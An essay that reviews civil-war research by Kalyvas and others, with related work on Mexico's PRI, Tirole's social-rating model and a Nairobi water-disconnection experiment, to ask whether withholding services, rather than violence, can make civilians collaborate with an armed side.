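# Can selective denial of services replace selective violence in producing collaboration?

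## How armed control produces collaboration in civil wars

In a civil war, each side needs civilians to help it and to stop helping its rival. The standard explanation is that sides achieve this through armed control, because soldiers who stay in a place can punish and protect individuals there. It is an open question whether an actor that controls bank accounts, phone lines and travel permits could get the same help without physical force.

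Suppose a villager tells the army where the rebels sleep, and the rebels find out. They might shoot him. If they run the local payment system, they might instead freeze his account, so that the next morning he cannot buy fuel. Either way, the punishment falls on one person for one act, and his neighbours learn from it. But the man whose account is frozen is still alive, presumably furious, and able to walk to the nearest army post.

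The frozen account is a case of selective denial, which is withholding a service, account or permit from an individual because of that person's conduct. It comes in three forms. A freeze locks up the person's money or property. A cutoff ends a service the person has been using, such as a phone line. An access privilege is a service or permit given only to people who earn it by cooperating. The denier might be a government, a bank, an occupying authority or an AI system in charge of the accounts. Denial is less effective when the target has an outside option, which is another source of the same thing, such as cash, a foreign bank or the rival's clinic. It may also have armed backing from soldiers or police who enforce it and guard the means of denial.

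No published study seems to have tested whether selective denial of services, without armed backing, can produce collaboration as armed control does. The theory of how armed control produces collaboration is still a good place to start, because it breaks the process into parts.

### Telling friend from enemy

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas set out the theory that much later work tests or amends. It concerns irregular war, which has no front lines and in which fighters hide among civilians. Kalyvas calls the difficulty of telling them apart the identification problem. American and allied forces in Vietnam ran nearly two million small-unit operations between 1966 and 1968, and by a CIA estimate fewer than 1 percent of them made contact with the insurgents. Villagers often knew who the insurgents were but mostly kept quiet out of sympathy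 or fear. Insurgents, in turn, struggle to identify informers. Between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German action.

Both sides want popular support, but Kalyvas thinks the phrase confuses attitudes with behaviour, and the two diverge in war. He borrows an example from Hiep Hoa, a village in South Vietnam. A rice farmer there might attend an antigovernment rally at midnight, watched by a communist organiser, and vote in a government election the next day, watched by the hamlet chief. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents, would report that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution. The village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-communists. Nobody could tell the farmer's sympathies from either count, so Kalyvas sets motives aside and studies what people do.

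Collaboration means acts that help one side, such as informing, working or fighting for it. Compliance means only obeying a rule or staying passive. Defection means collaborating with the rival of the side that rules where one lives. An armed group would like everyone's active help, but it will settle for active help from a few people if the rest stay passive and don't help its rival. At minimum, it asks people not to betray it. Kalyvas cites evidence that only about 5 percent of a population are active, militant supporters, and in hamlets under government control the Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators.

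The difference between compliance and collaboration matters for selective denial because compliance is easier to get. If the threat of a freeze on services makes a village pay its taxes, it has produced compliance, but it produces collaboration only when someone comes forward and gives information.

### Seven channels from control to collaboration

Control is the degree to which one side rules a place and keeps its rival out. Kalyvas's central proposition is that the more control a side has, the more people collaborate with it and the fewer defect. He argues that the causation runs mainly from control to collaboration. Shining Path, the Maoist insurgents of Peru, took the Ene Valley in 1988, and its peasants joined them. When the army began retaking the valley in 1991, the same peasants joined the militias that fought the insurgents. The committee that gave Kalyvas's book the Woodrow Wilson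 Foundation award (2007) stated its premise as follows: most people prefer to collaborate with the side that can best guarantee their survival, whatever their sympathies.

The refugee camps of the Vietnam War are perhaps his best evidence. Forced evacuation turned many resentful peasants into Vietcong sympathisers and brought Vietcong cadres into government-held territory, which worried American officials. Yet the camps never became a security problem, and most refugees tended to collaborate with the government. Because the government held the ground around the camps, we cannot use the case to separate the effect of its soldiers from the effect of anything it handed out.

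Kalyvas describes seven ways that an armed group's control produces collaboration. Any claim about what each would require without arms is an inference.

Armed control produces collaboration most obviously through coercion. A side that holds a place can carry out its threats, so its opponents flee, fall silent or change sides, and most other people comply. Kalyvas thinks threats work especially well when the group also lets people switch to its side. An actor that can only withhold services would have to impose a loss greater than the benefit of defecting, on people who have no good alternative.

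Control also lets an armed group shield people who cooperate with it from punishment by its rival. German reports from occupied Ukraine stressed how exposed potential collaborators were to partisan reprisals when there was no garrison nearby. In Long An province, south of Saigon, many more people joined Party-run groups once the Vietcong controlled large parts of the province in 1960, because the government had lost the informers who might have exposed them. A service provider would need somebody to protect its cooperators from the rival's gunmen, since a bank, for example, cannot do that itself.

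Long rule socialises people into supporting those who govern them. In many parts of South Vietnam, the Vietcong had been the effective government for more than twenty years, and young men joined them as a matter of course. Their families then tended to support them too. To reproduce this effect without arms, an actor would have to dominate schooling, jobs and news for years while no rival recruited the same young men.

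Armed control also makes an actor credible, because civilians would rather side with the expected winner and local control is the best evidence most of them have of who that will be. During the war against the French, peasants in Long An could see that the Vietminh, the communist-led independence movement, slept in the villages while the village councils slept in outposts with the soldiers. Control over services would give civilians similar evidence only if they believed that the same actor would still control access to services after the war, whichever army won.

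Control makes it possible to deliver benefits. The Vietcong carried out land reform where they ruled, which was not necessarily where landlords exploited peasants most. Rents fell as Vietcong control rose, and farmers near main roads and military posts paid much higher rents. This evidence seems to support using services to produce collaboration, but Kalyvas holds that violence outweighs benefits where the two compete. The provider would also need a way to get goods to people when an armed rival can rob them, tax them or forbid them to accept the goods.

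Monitoring is the sixth channel. A side in control can register inhabitants, keep lists and notice strangers. A 1942 German report from the occupied Soviet Union credited local mayors and policemen with stopping new partisan bands from forming, partly because they registered and screened all new arrivals. A side could do some of this from a distance with payment records and phone data, as long as people kept using the services and somebody could work out from the records who was helping whom.

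Finally, a reputation for supporting one side can become self-fulfilling. On the Philippine island of Leyte, guerrillas took the people of Tacloban for friends of Japan because they lived in a town with a Japanese garrison. The townspeople came to fear the guerrillas, with reason, and where they happened to live became a political identity. A service provider could get the same effect if its rival began to treat the provider's customers as enemies, but those customers would then need protection.

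Benefits and monitoring carry over to services fairly easily, but shielding hardly does. Kalyvas writes that violence matters more indirectly than directly, because it makes the other six channels possible. If he is right, an actor without guns has to replace the punishment itself and also find another way to make each of those channels work.

### Why the target matters

Punishment deters only if it depends on what people do. If a side kills informers and leaves everyone else alone, a villager can stay safe by not informing. If it shells the whole village after each ambush, keeping quiet does not protect him, and he may be safer with the other side if it can take him in. Selective violence punishes individuals for acts that somebody attributes to them, while indiscriminate violence hits people for belonging to a group or living in a place, whatever they did. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level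 Studies of Violence in Civil War*, likens selective violence to law enforcement.

Staying out of the fighting gave men little safety in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where the communist-led resistance army ELAS fought German occupation troops and local militias in 1943–44. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, counted the dead among some 45,000 rural inhabitants. The Germans and militiamen killed 353 civilians, and the rebels killed 372. Among civilian men of military age, 4.82 percent died, compared with 4.25 percent of local fighters on both sides. The gap is small and rests on only 34 dead fighters, but it is enough to reject the idea that staying home was the safe option. About 68 percent of the killings by the occupation side were indiscriminate, compared with 31 percent of those by the rebels, who had better local information and also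 recruited more successfully.

Bombing is a harder test, since planes cannot pick out informers. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) tracked who controlled the smallest population units over time, using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of the bombs from the reasons for dropping them. They found that bombing civilians systematically shifted control toward the Vietcong. But they also cite Jason Lyall's work on Chechnya, where Russian shelling suppressed rebel attacks. So the claim is that indiscriminate violence often backfires, particularly when the rival can offer protection.

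Armies still use indiscriminate violence because it takes little effort. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2004) argues that selective violence requires far more resources, mostly information, and that most groups adopt it only as a war goes on. The same reasoning should apply to services. Shutting off the phones in a whole district is easy, but it gives nobody there a reason to refuse to help the rival.

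Information depends on control, and Kalyvas uses this to predict where killing will happen. He divides a country at war into five zones, from full government control in zone 1 to full rebel control in zone 5. The government dominates zone 2 and the rebels dominate zone 4, but neither keeps the other out. In zone 3 the two are evenly matched. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas predicts that each side will kill selectively mainly in the zone it dominates but does not fully control, and indiscriminately in the zones its enemy controls. He expects the ruling side to have little need to kill in zones 1 and 5.

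Kalyvas makes the surprising prediction that there will be no selective violence in zone 3, where control is evenly contested. Selective violence relies on denunciation, which means informing one side about a person said to help the other, and the victim's friends there can denounce the denouncer in return. Denial of services would not fit these zones neatly, because a bank in zone 1 can freeze the account of someone in zone 5.

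### What the tests found

Kalyvas first tested the theory in the Argolid, in about seventy villages according to *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, his report on a later research grant. He reconstructed the war in each village from interviews, court archives and secondary sources, and coded who controlled the village. His chapter *Empirics II* reports that the results broadly support the theory. Some villages had less violence than the theory predicts, perhaps because people who had spared one another early in the war kept reciprocating. Others had more, which he suspects was due to revenge.

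The grant report adds a comparison with Almopia, a region in northern Greece that was similar in many respects but ethnically divided. Almopia was considerably less violent, the opposite of what we would expect if hatred between groups drove the killing. The difference was apparently due to how the two sides fought there, including the government's ability to move people out of the mountains and close to well-defended towns.

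Far more data exist for Vietnam, where the US Department of Defense used its Hamlet Evaluation System to rate, monthly and quarterly, how far the government had pacified each hamlet. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher 2009) compares these ratings with records of violence against civilians. The Vietcong killed selectively mainly where they had predominant but incomplete control. South Vietnamese and American forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the hamlets most firmly under Vietcong control. The most contested hamlets had less violence than either of these groups of hamlets. These findings fit the five-zone model, though the ratings came from one of the warring sides.

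Both tests try to explain where killing occurs. They do not measure how much collaboration comes from shielding compared with monitoring or fear. For evidence on these channels, Kalyvas relies on many anecdotes from dozens of wars. The hamlet data do little to show which channels an unarmed actor could do without.

Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, reduce the theory to a small game. An armed group has a level of control α, between 0 and 1, over a place. A disloyal citizen gains r by defecting, and the group loses s if the defection succeeds. Any attempt alerts the group, which then has a suspect and must kill or release him. The suspect is the real defector with probability α, so accuracy rises with control. If the group kills the wrong person, the defector gets away and the group loses a further c. A defector who is killed gets a payoff of −1.

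Killing then benefits the group only when α is above c/(s + c), and defecting benefits the citizen only up to α = r/(1 + r). If s = 0.5, c = 0.1 and r = 1, the group is too unsure of its suspect to kill when α is below about 0.17. Between 0.17 and 0.5, people defect and the group kills suspects for it. Above 0.5, the threat of being killed deters everyone from defecting. (The middle range exists only if c is smaller than s times r.) There are therefore no killings where the threat works best, and a system of selective denial that worked well might likewise show very few freezes.

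Kikuta and colleagues also built the game to challenge the original tests. Kalyvas treats control as given, set largely by military strength and geography. In practice, armed groups bargain over it, openly or tacitly, and in conflict data for Africa 34 percent of territorial transfers involved no violence. A group that is good at punishing civilians can accept shared control, while a group that is better at battle will fight for full control. Intermediate control is therefore disproportionately found where killing civilians works, so simple regressions, including those in Kalyvas's book, overstate the effect of intermediate control itself. The Greek results should probably be given somewhat less weight for this reason.

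Violence can be selective in intention and still hit the wrong people. The best-documented example is the Phoenix Program, an effort to capture or kill members of the Vietcong's underground organisation. Its files for 1971–72 list about 59,000 suspects, roughly 8,000 of whom investigators had confirmed as members. The programme captured or killed 27,208 people on the list, of whom 475 were confirmed members. Kalyvas and Kocher estimate that it victimised at least 38 innocent people for every real agent. Counting only the dead, their estimate most favourable to the programme is 4.7 innocent people for every agent.

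The list was much more accurate than the results of acting on it. By the same estimate, 40 to 55 percent of the people on it were Vietcong, but the real agents mostly escaped while innocent people were caught. Denial might do better than force here, because a bank can freeze an account without having to catch its owner. Freezing the account of everyone on the list would still have hit about one innocent person per agent, and an agent could have kept his money somewhere else.

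Later studies, several of which Kalyvas reviews, found that armed groups can sometimes learn who did what in areas they do not fully control. Gonzalo Vargas studied Barrancabermeja, a Colombian city that right-wing paramilitaries took from left-wing guerrillas neighbourhood by neighbourhood. Violence there shifted from indiscriminate to selective, as the theory predicts, but the paramilitaries also killed selectively in areas that the guerrillas nearly controlled. They got their information primarily from guerrilla defectors and needed few civilian informers. Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas largely under Palestinian control, which they attributed to the quality of its information and the huge gap in power. Rex Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government could also gather intelligence in contested and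 rebel areas, perhaps because the threat of random attack pushed civilians to talk.

Laia Balcells found a different kind of limit in the Spanish Civil War, which had front lines. The first round of killing behind those lines was worst in towns where the prewar vote had been close, so old political rivalry mattered more there than the hunt for informers.

The findings on information help the case for selective denial, since a service provider without troops could learn who defected only from a distance. Vargas also found that guerrillas in Barrancabermeja relied more on kidnapping and expropriating assets than on murder. Expropriating someone's assets is similar to freezing their account, but the guerrillas who did it were armed.

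## Three answers to the question

The guerrillas who seized people's assets in Barrancabermeja could also have shot them, so we cannot tell whether losing property would have been enough by itself. Existing research suggests three answers: denial can replace violence, it cannot, or it works only when backed by armed force. Hardly any of these studies address the whole question. They are about Mexican elections, public ratings of citizens, or rebel governance, so each position is partly a reconstruction.

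### Denial can replace violence

Mexico is probably the best real case for this view. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed from 1929 to 2000 while holding regular elections that other parties could contest. In *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), Beatriz Magaloni argues that neither force nor fraud was the main reason the party's rule lasted. Before the economic crisis of 1982, the PRI won most elections by large margins with little cheating. It used the results to locate its supporters and opponents, gave supporters access to government funds, and cut off defectors. Magaloni notes that repression often backfires by pushing opponents into armed revolt, whereas this system gave people a stake in the party's survival.

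According to Wayne Cornelius, quoted in Magaloni's *The Politics of Vote Buying* (2006), individual voters could get anything from a small kitchen appliance to a land title or a public job. Magaloni adds that experts disagree about how the vote buying worked and how much it helped the party survive.

The party also threatened whole towns. In *Tragic Brilliance*, Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2003) model this threat and report that municipal data support the model. According to a Hoover Institution article, local governments got an average of 80 percent of their money from higher levels of government. If a town elected the opposition, the PRI withheld the money. According to Weingast (2003), the threat works only if the difference between reward and punishment is large enough that even people who prefer the opposition support the PRI.

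If most towns had switched together, they could have won the national government and control of its funds. But no town wanted to go first and bear the punishment alone. So the PRI could keep winning with the votes of people who disliked it, even if most towns preferred somebody else.

The threat weakened when the debt crisis of the 1980s cut the PRI's revenue, leaving it less to withhold, and trade with the United States gave some towns another way to prosper. The Hoover Institution article reports that the municipalities that defected to the main opposition party had higher incomes, faster growth and more foreign trade. Others followed, especially after the peso crisis of 1994. The opposition won about 8 percent of single-member congressional districts in 1994 and nearly 50 percent in 1997.

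Denial therefore seems to have helped an unpopular party stay in power for decades. It even produced some active help, since the party rewarded politicians with office for filling rallies and keeping their districts quiet. But taking money from a town is not selective denial in the strict sense, because the town's PRI voters lose out too. Voting for the PRI was also much safer than informing on a guerrilla, because for most of this period no rival army could punish PRI voters. Force had also played a part, since victorious warlords founded the party after a long war, and Magaloni accepts that it kept using some repression.

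A comparison in Kalyvas suggests how much the absence of a rival may matter. Peasants in Mozambique and Tanzania were equally unhappy about the new villages their governments had created. In Mozambique, thousands joined the RENAMO rebels, but only after RENAMO had taken military control of the area. In Tanzania, no insurgent group challenged the state, so the discontent never fed an insurgency. A government that rules through funds and permits might likewise look secure because no rival is challenging it.

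The PRI's best-documented threat was against towns, but *Digital Dystopia*, by the economist Jean Tirole (2021), models a state that puts pressure on individuals. Each person in the model decides whether to treat others decently and whether to obey the government. People want others to think them decent, but others care little about their politics. If the government publishes the two kinds of behaviour separately, only people who don't mind obeying will obey. It gets more obedience by merging them into one public rating that is good only for people who are both decent and obedient, because strangers who see a bad rating cannot tell whether the person disobeyed the government or treated others badly.

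Suppose that behaving decently lowers a man's payoff by 1 but gives him satisfaction v, somewhere between 0 and 1. Obeying lowers his payoff by θ, and a good rating raises it by R. He will do both if v − 1 + R is at least θ. If R is 0.6 and θ is 0.2, he obeys as long as v is at least 0.6. If θ is 0.7, no possible value of v is high enough, so he dissents. Since he has then lost the good rating, he has no reason to behave decently either. (In the full model, R depends on how everyone else behaves.) So the rating gets people with mild objections to obey but has no effect on the most determined opponents, who matter most in a civil war.

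The state can tie services to the same rating. Local pilots of China's social credit system, which were Tirole's main inspiration, included higher prices for some services and bans on buying others. He expects a government to combine shame with material penalties. It can also blacklist anyone who associates with dissenters. People then shun dissenters to protect their own ratings, and others obey for fear of being shunned. Shunning a dissenter is about as close as the model gets to collaboration, since the rest of it concerns compliance.

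Tirole calls the paper an exercise in social science fiction and does not expect soft control always to replace brute force. The rating fails among people who know each other well, as in families and villages, because they already know who is decent and can ignore it. That's a serious problem for applying the model to irregular war, which is often fought in villages. Material penalties might still work there even if shame does not, since a frozen account would hurt whatever the neighbours thought of its owner. The government also has to suppress competing ratings, since a private company would leave politics out of its own. And it has to follow a known rule, because if officials hand out bad ratings in revenge, the ratings no longer indicate who is decent and people stop looking at them.

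According to Tirole, a government that could jail its opponents would deny them services instead mostly because it costs less. Courts and prisons are expensive once the state has to punish more than a small minority. Jailing dissidents also brings foreign condemnation.

Denial has other advantages, though these are inferences from how it works rather than findings. A bank can unfreeze an account when it discovers a mistake, and being able to reverse mistakes would have helped many victims of the Phoenix Program. It can also unfreeze the account when the owner starts to cooperate, which gives him a reason to do so. Whoever controls the services can begin by raising someone's prices, then stop his travel, and take his savings only if he persists. Because denial leaves no body, it may also provoke less resentment. Kalyvas quotes the writer Germaine de Staël, who observed two centuries ago that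 the children and friends of the dead draw more strength from resentment than the victims did from their opinions. It is harder to say whether people resent a neighbour's ruin much less than his death.

Kalyvas gives this position some support, since he expects little killing where one side is fully in control. People there mostly deal with clerks, employers and registrars, and they obey without seeing anybody shot. But killing would be just as rare whether the clerks could secure obedience without the soldiers or everyone obeyed because of the soldiers, so its rarity can't settle the question.

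### Denial cannot replace violence

The case against replacement starts with Kalyvas's argument that as a war goes on, civilians' choices depend less on benefits and more on violence, so they increasingly collaborate with the side they fear rather than the side they prefer.

One reason is that wars wreck local economies, which leaves both sides with fewer benefits to hand out, except perhaps where they can sell opium, coca or minerals. Kalyvas's best example comes from David Elliott's research on Vietnam's Mekong Delta. Wealthier peasants fled their villages, and the Vietcong gave their land to the poor. But the insecurity that had emptied the land also made it dangerous and unprofitable to farm, so survival replaced land as the rural population's main worry. The Vietcong recruited mainly by persuasion between 1957 and 1962, but later they often relied on a compulsory draft.

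People also put survival ahead of their preferences. In a partly autobiographical novel by the Italian writer Beppe Fenoglio, a peasant tells an anti-Fascist partisan that the villagers know his side is better but live in constant fear. A group that people like but do not fear is at a disadvantage if its rival is feared, and a group that is neither liked nor feared is worse off still. Kalyvas illustrates this with a failed Vietcong mortar attack on a Vietnamese village, which gave the villagers a powerful reason to dislike the Vietcong without making them any more afraid. An unarmed denier could easily end up in the same position, because freezing a man's account gives him a strong reason to hate whoever froze it but no reason to fear for his life.

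Kalyvas cites the political scientists David Mason and Dale Krane for the claim that most benefits an armed side can deliver will not make up for a high risk of violent reprisal from its rival. If informing on the rebels carries a one-in-ten chance of death, few things a bank can give or take away will persuade a villager to do it.

But Mason and Krane (1989), in *The Political Economy of Death Squads*, use the case of El Salvador to argue that dependent regimes escalate repression because they lack the institutions, money or political will for reform, not because repression works. By that reasoning, a government with a working payment system and good records might have milder options than El Salvador's had, though it would still have to deal with the reprisals.

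Kalyvas and Tirole also seem to disagree about cost. Kalyvas quotes an earlier writer's view that violence brings returns far out of proportion to the time, energy and materials it takes, while Tirole thinks repression is expensive. I suspect both are right, because Tirole has courts and prisons in mind and an insurgent may need only a rifle.

According to Kalyvas, an armed side can threaten credible sanctions only where it can keep soldiers, and their absence lets the rival in. A British military attaché reported something similar from the Peloponnese in February 1949, near the end of the Greek Civil War. When government troops occupied areas that the guerrillas had held, civilians were surly and suspicious for the first few days. Once they realised that the troops meant to stay this time, they became much more cooperative, particularly in providing intelligence. This is one report by an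 observer friendly to the government, but it concerns the kind of help that a side withholding services would want.

Imposing a freeze may not require a garrison. But without soldiers to stop them, the rival's fighters can rob the bank's branch, smash the phone mast or kill people who still use either service.

This position's weak point is that Kalyvas mostly discusses benefits, while denial takes away something people already depend on. As the war gets worse and food or medicine becomes scarce, any remaining source becomes more valuable, and whoever controls it gains power over people. Denial can also threaten survival, since someone who controls a diabetic's only supply of insulin can threaten his life without a gun. Kalyvas thinks fear has to come first and loyalty can follow, but he does not claim that fear is enough in the long run.

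### Denial works only with force behind it

Armed groups usually use both violence and services, and the third position holds that each depends on the other. Keister and Slantchev (2014), in *Statebreakers to Statemakers*, model rebels who need food, fighters, shelter and information from civilians. They can coerce people, provide services such as courts and clinics, and adjust their ideology. Coercion and services are complements in the model, meaning each makes the other more effective. Coercion makes it riskier to support the government, so the rebels' services face less competition. Services make coercion easier to bear, much as people resent a tax less when they can see what it pays for.

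In one version of the model, compliance equals cˣ(c + g)¹⁻ˣ, where c is coercion, g is services, and x is the distance between the rebels' policies and what the typical civilian wants, from 0 to 1. Suppose the rebels have 12 to spend, a unit of coercion costs 3, and a unit of services costs 1. If x is 0.5, spending everything on coercion produces compliance of 4. The best mix is three units of each, which produces about 4.2. Spending everything on services produces no compliance, because the formula multiplies by cˣ, which is zero when there is no coercion.

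The result changes if x is 0. The formula then reduces to c + g, and services alone produce 12, while coercion alone still produces 4. In this version, services can replace coercion, but only for a ruler whose policies people already like, not for an actor that wants people to collaborate against their sympathies.

Keister and Slantchev assume that coercion and services are complements and do not test this. Civilians make no decisions in their model. The services are general, such as a clinic for the district, and no individual loses access to them for informing. The model is useful for showing where the argument for combining coercion and services comes from.

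The cases they discuss fit reasonably well. Che Guevara had built support in Cuba by providing medical care, and he occasionally did the same while leading guerrillas in Bolivia. The Bolivians mostly refused to help him and eventually informed on his group, and he proposed to use terror to make them comply. In the Syrian city of Raqqa, the Islamic State group ran utilities, bakeries and courts, and it seems at first to have kept sentences light to avoid offending people. By 2014, it was publicly crucifying some people who broke its religious laws. Both groups were armed throughout, so neither case shows what services alone would have done.

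Denial can also backfire in the model. If a government blocks humanitarian aid, the rebels' services become more expensive to provide. Keister and Slantchev predict that the rebels will respond with more coercion and more extreme policies, which an unarmed denier could not stop.

Keister and Slantchev count a standing threat as coercion, even if the ruler seldom carries it out. Supporters of the third position can therefore offer their own explanation for places where Kalyvas expects little killing. They can argue that a clerk's refusal to provide services works there because people know he can call on others to use force.

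The economist Eli Berman and the political scientist David Laitin come closer to selective denial in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (2008). They treat armed religious groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah as clubs. Where the government provides little, the club offers its members services such as schooling, health care and help in hard times, and it can exclude anyone it distrusts. A member who knows about a planned attack could sell the information, and the temptation grows with the value of the target. But if he defects, he loses services that he cannot easily get elsewhere. The club also demands sacrifices that deter people with good prospects outside it, who would be the most tempted to leave.

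Berman and Laitin expect such groups to attack valuable targets with less risk of betrayal, and they find support for this in data on the lethality of attacks in the Middle East. Keeping such attacks secret demands much more loyalty than voting for the PRI. But the evidence concerns committed members, who may differ a great deal from ordinary villagers. Hamas also kills suspected informers, so a member who considers defecting risks his life as well as his access to services.

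### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement is about the size of the penalty. Those who think denial can replace violence believe losing a bank account, a job or the right to travel can outweigh what people gain by defecting. Kalyvas would reply that few losses compare with death, particularly when the rival is also threatening to kill. The answer probably depends on what the side denying services asks for, since people risk less by voting as they are told than by informing on a guerrilla.

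Whoever denies services also has to know who defected. The PRI could see how a town voted from the election returns, and Tirole assumes that the state observes everyone's behaviour. In the civil wars Kalyvas studies, the information comes from neighbours, who talk when they feel safe. Digital records might replace these informers, and Anita Gohdes has found that in Syria the government's control of the internet was linked to how it chose its victims. If records cannot identify defectors without local informers, selective denial requires some of the collaboration it is meant to produce.

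The replacement view is weakest on protection from a violent rival. The PRI did not have to contend with gunmen who killed people for cooperating, and Tirole's model does not include them. For Kalyvas, this problem is close to decisive. Research on aid projects in war zones bears on whether benefits can produce information despite the threat. An actor that can deny services but has no soldiers might at best hide the people who cooperate with it or move them away.

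The effect of armed backing is hard to isolate because almost every actor that denies services has some. The useful cases are those in which the actor has no forces where the target lives. If people there still change sides or give information, that is evidence against the third position. If they only stop doing business with the rival, denial has produced compliance, but it is still unclear whether it can produce collaboration.

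Whether people have alternatives matters to all three positions. Mexican towns left the PRI when trade gave them another source of income, and the clubs Berman and Laitin describe keep members who have few alternatives. An armed group can make people depend on its services by closing a rival's clinic or stopping smugglers at a checkpoint. An unarmed group has to find people who already lack alternatives, or persuade other providers to turn them away too.

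## How large the penalty has to be

Someone who is thinking of helping the rebels will want to know how much he could gain, how badly the government could hurt him for it, and how likely it is to find out. Kalyvas combines these in one inequality. Let i be the gain from defecting, u the penalty, and p the chance that the ruling side catches a defector. The threat deters him if

pu > (1 − p)i

The left side is his expected loss. The right side is his expected gain, which he gets only if he escapes. The threat therefore works when p is greater than i/(i + u).

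The smaller the penalty for defecting, the higher the chance of being caught has to be to deter it. Suppose, for illustration, that defecting brings a gain of 1, which a defector loses if caught, and that death counts as a penalty of 100. An army that shoots informers then deters them if the chance of catching each one is above about 1 percent. If a bank closes their accounts instead, and that loss counts as 5, the chance has to be above about 17 percent. For a penalty of 1, it has to be above 50 percent.

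This is fairly good news for denial, because the penalty can be far milder than death if detection is good enough. But Kalyvas ties detection to armed control. In his theory, p, the probability of detection, is highest where one side rules alone and falls to zero where its rival rules alone, so he expects only martyrs to defect under full control. A bank would have to keep p high some other way.

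The gain from defecting also varies. Kalyvas expects armed groups to offer more for collaboration where their control is weaker. If the rebels raise their offer from 1 to 5, the bank has to catch half of all defectors instead of a sixth. For the army, catching one in twenty is still enough.

People may also ignore very small risks. Kalyvas asked several Greeks why villagers had denounced their neighbours despite a small chance of retaliation. They pointed out that many locals drive very dangerously even though they know they might crash. If people treat a 1 percent chance of death as zero, the army has to catch more defectors than the inequality implies, and the advantage of a severe penalty shrinks somewhat.

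### What changes when the penalty is a lost service

Kalyvas had prison, torture and death in mind. Applying his inequality to services requires additions that he did not make and that nobody seems to have tested in a war.

The penalty deters less when people have an outside option that replaces some of what they lose. Suppose a man would be worse off by 5 without his account, but can make up 80 percent of that with cash and a cousin's account. His loss is then 1, so the bank has to catch more than 50 percent of defectors to deter him, up from 17 percent. In general, if he can replace a share s of the loss, p has to exceed i/(i + (1 − s)u).

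A defector who is denied services may also keep what the rebels gave him. In Kalyvas's inequality, a defector gets nothing if the ruling side catches him, which makes sense if it kills him, but a man who loses his bank account can still spend the rebels' cash. Deterring him then requires pu > i, which raises the threshold for a penalty of 5 from a 17 to a 20 percent chance of being caught. If outside options have reduced the penalty to 1, defecting leaves him no worse off even if the bank is certain to catch him.

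The rival's violence makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the rebels kill 5 percent of the people who cooperate with the government. If death counts as a loss of 100, cooperating carries an expected loss of 5. The man will cooperate only if he expects to lose more by defecting, so p has to exceed (i + 5)/(i + u). That threshold is about 6 percent when the penalty is 100 but 100 percent when the penalty is 5, so the smaller penalty fails even if the bank catches every defector.

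Smaller risks are easier to offset. If the rebels kill 1 percent of cooperators, the bank has to catch a third of defectors, and if they kill 2 percent, it has to catch half. These figures depend on the assumption that death is twenty times as bad as losing the account. For a family that lives on a monthly transfer and has no savings, the ratio might be much lower.

These calculations also assume that he has to pick a side. If the bank punishes only people who help the rebels, and the rebels kill only people who help the government, someone who does nothing avoids both penalties, though the deaths in the Argolid show that this isn't always true. The bank again needs to catch only 17 percent of defectors to stop him from defecting, however many cooperators the rebels kill. So denial might keep people passive even where it is unlikely to make them inform. To get information, the bank would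 have to penalise silence as well, or offer informers enough to outweigh the risk of death.

### When denial can kill

Some services are worth far more than 5. If cutting off the heating in winter kills one in twenty of the people who lose it, the risk of death alone is an expected loss of 5, and they also suffer from the cold. For a patient who depends on a single supplier of a drug, the loss could come close to 100, so by the inequality, a threat to cut off the drug would need hardly more detection than a threat to shoot him.

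Withholding a vital drug takes longer to kill than shooting does. A patient with a week's supply left can give in during that week, and the supplier can then restore the drug, so the threat can still make him collaborate after the punishment has begun. But he can also use the week to flee or find a smuggler. A rival with a clinic could win him over for good by treating him. If he comes to believe the supplier will never relent, he has nothing more to lose by joining the rebels.

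The supplier also has to be willing to let the person it cuts off die. Staff at a bank or power company may refuse, or foreign partners may object, and people will treat the threat as a bluff if they suspect this.

Food and heat are hard to withhold from one person, because families share them. Cutting off a man's heating also punishes his children, who have helped nobody. This makes the denial less selective and may cause some of the resentment that comes from punishing the innocent. When a cutoff reliably kills, it is doubtful whether denial has replaced violence, because the supplier is still killing people, though without sending anyone to do it. It may also still need guards to stop desperate people from taking what they need.

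### Small penalties that people expect

Most research on withholding services concerns much milder losses. The best experiment comes from Nairobi, where the city's water company had been extending pipes into poor informal settlements since 2014. It lent landlords part of the cost of a connection, to be repaid with their monthly bills. By 2016, 40 percent of the newly connected landlords had never paid anything. Their contracts allowed the company to disconnect them, but by 2018, 82 percent of landlords were eligible for disconnection. The company couldn't cut them all off, so it disconnected a few without any consistent rule.

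*Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2020) tested a more credible threat in partnership with the company. The researchers divided the landlords in four settlements into 147 groups by street and chose about half of the groups at random. Within those groups, they randomly selected 327 compounds with large debts to receive disconnection notices, and staff delivered 299 of the notices. Staff posted each notice on the compound's door and beside the water tap. The company followed up with a text message and a phone call, then sent someone on deadline day to ask one last time. It cut off 96 compounds whose landlords had neither paid nor agreed on a payment plan.

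In streets without notices, 11 percent of comparable landlords made a payment within a month. The notices raised this share by 30 percentage points and the average payment by US$8.80, from about US$5. In a separate test, staff visited tenants to explain the debt and encourage them to press the landlord to pay. The visits had no effect.

The threat of disconnection seems to have accounted for most of the effect on payment. About two-thirds of the compounds that received a notice never lost their water, and only 27 of the 96 disconnected compounds made a payment afterwards. The company reconnected others once they agreed on a plan.

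The piped water wasn't worth very much to them, either. According to Africa Is a Country's *When economists shut off your water* (2023), it typically came one day a week for a few hours, and some customers had received none for months or years. Only 31 percent of households in the comparison group used piped water as their main source. Many others relied on public kiosks or boreholes, which they could still use after a disconnection.

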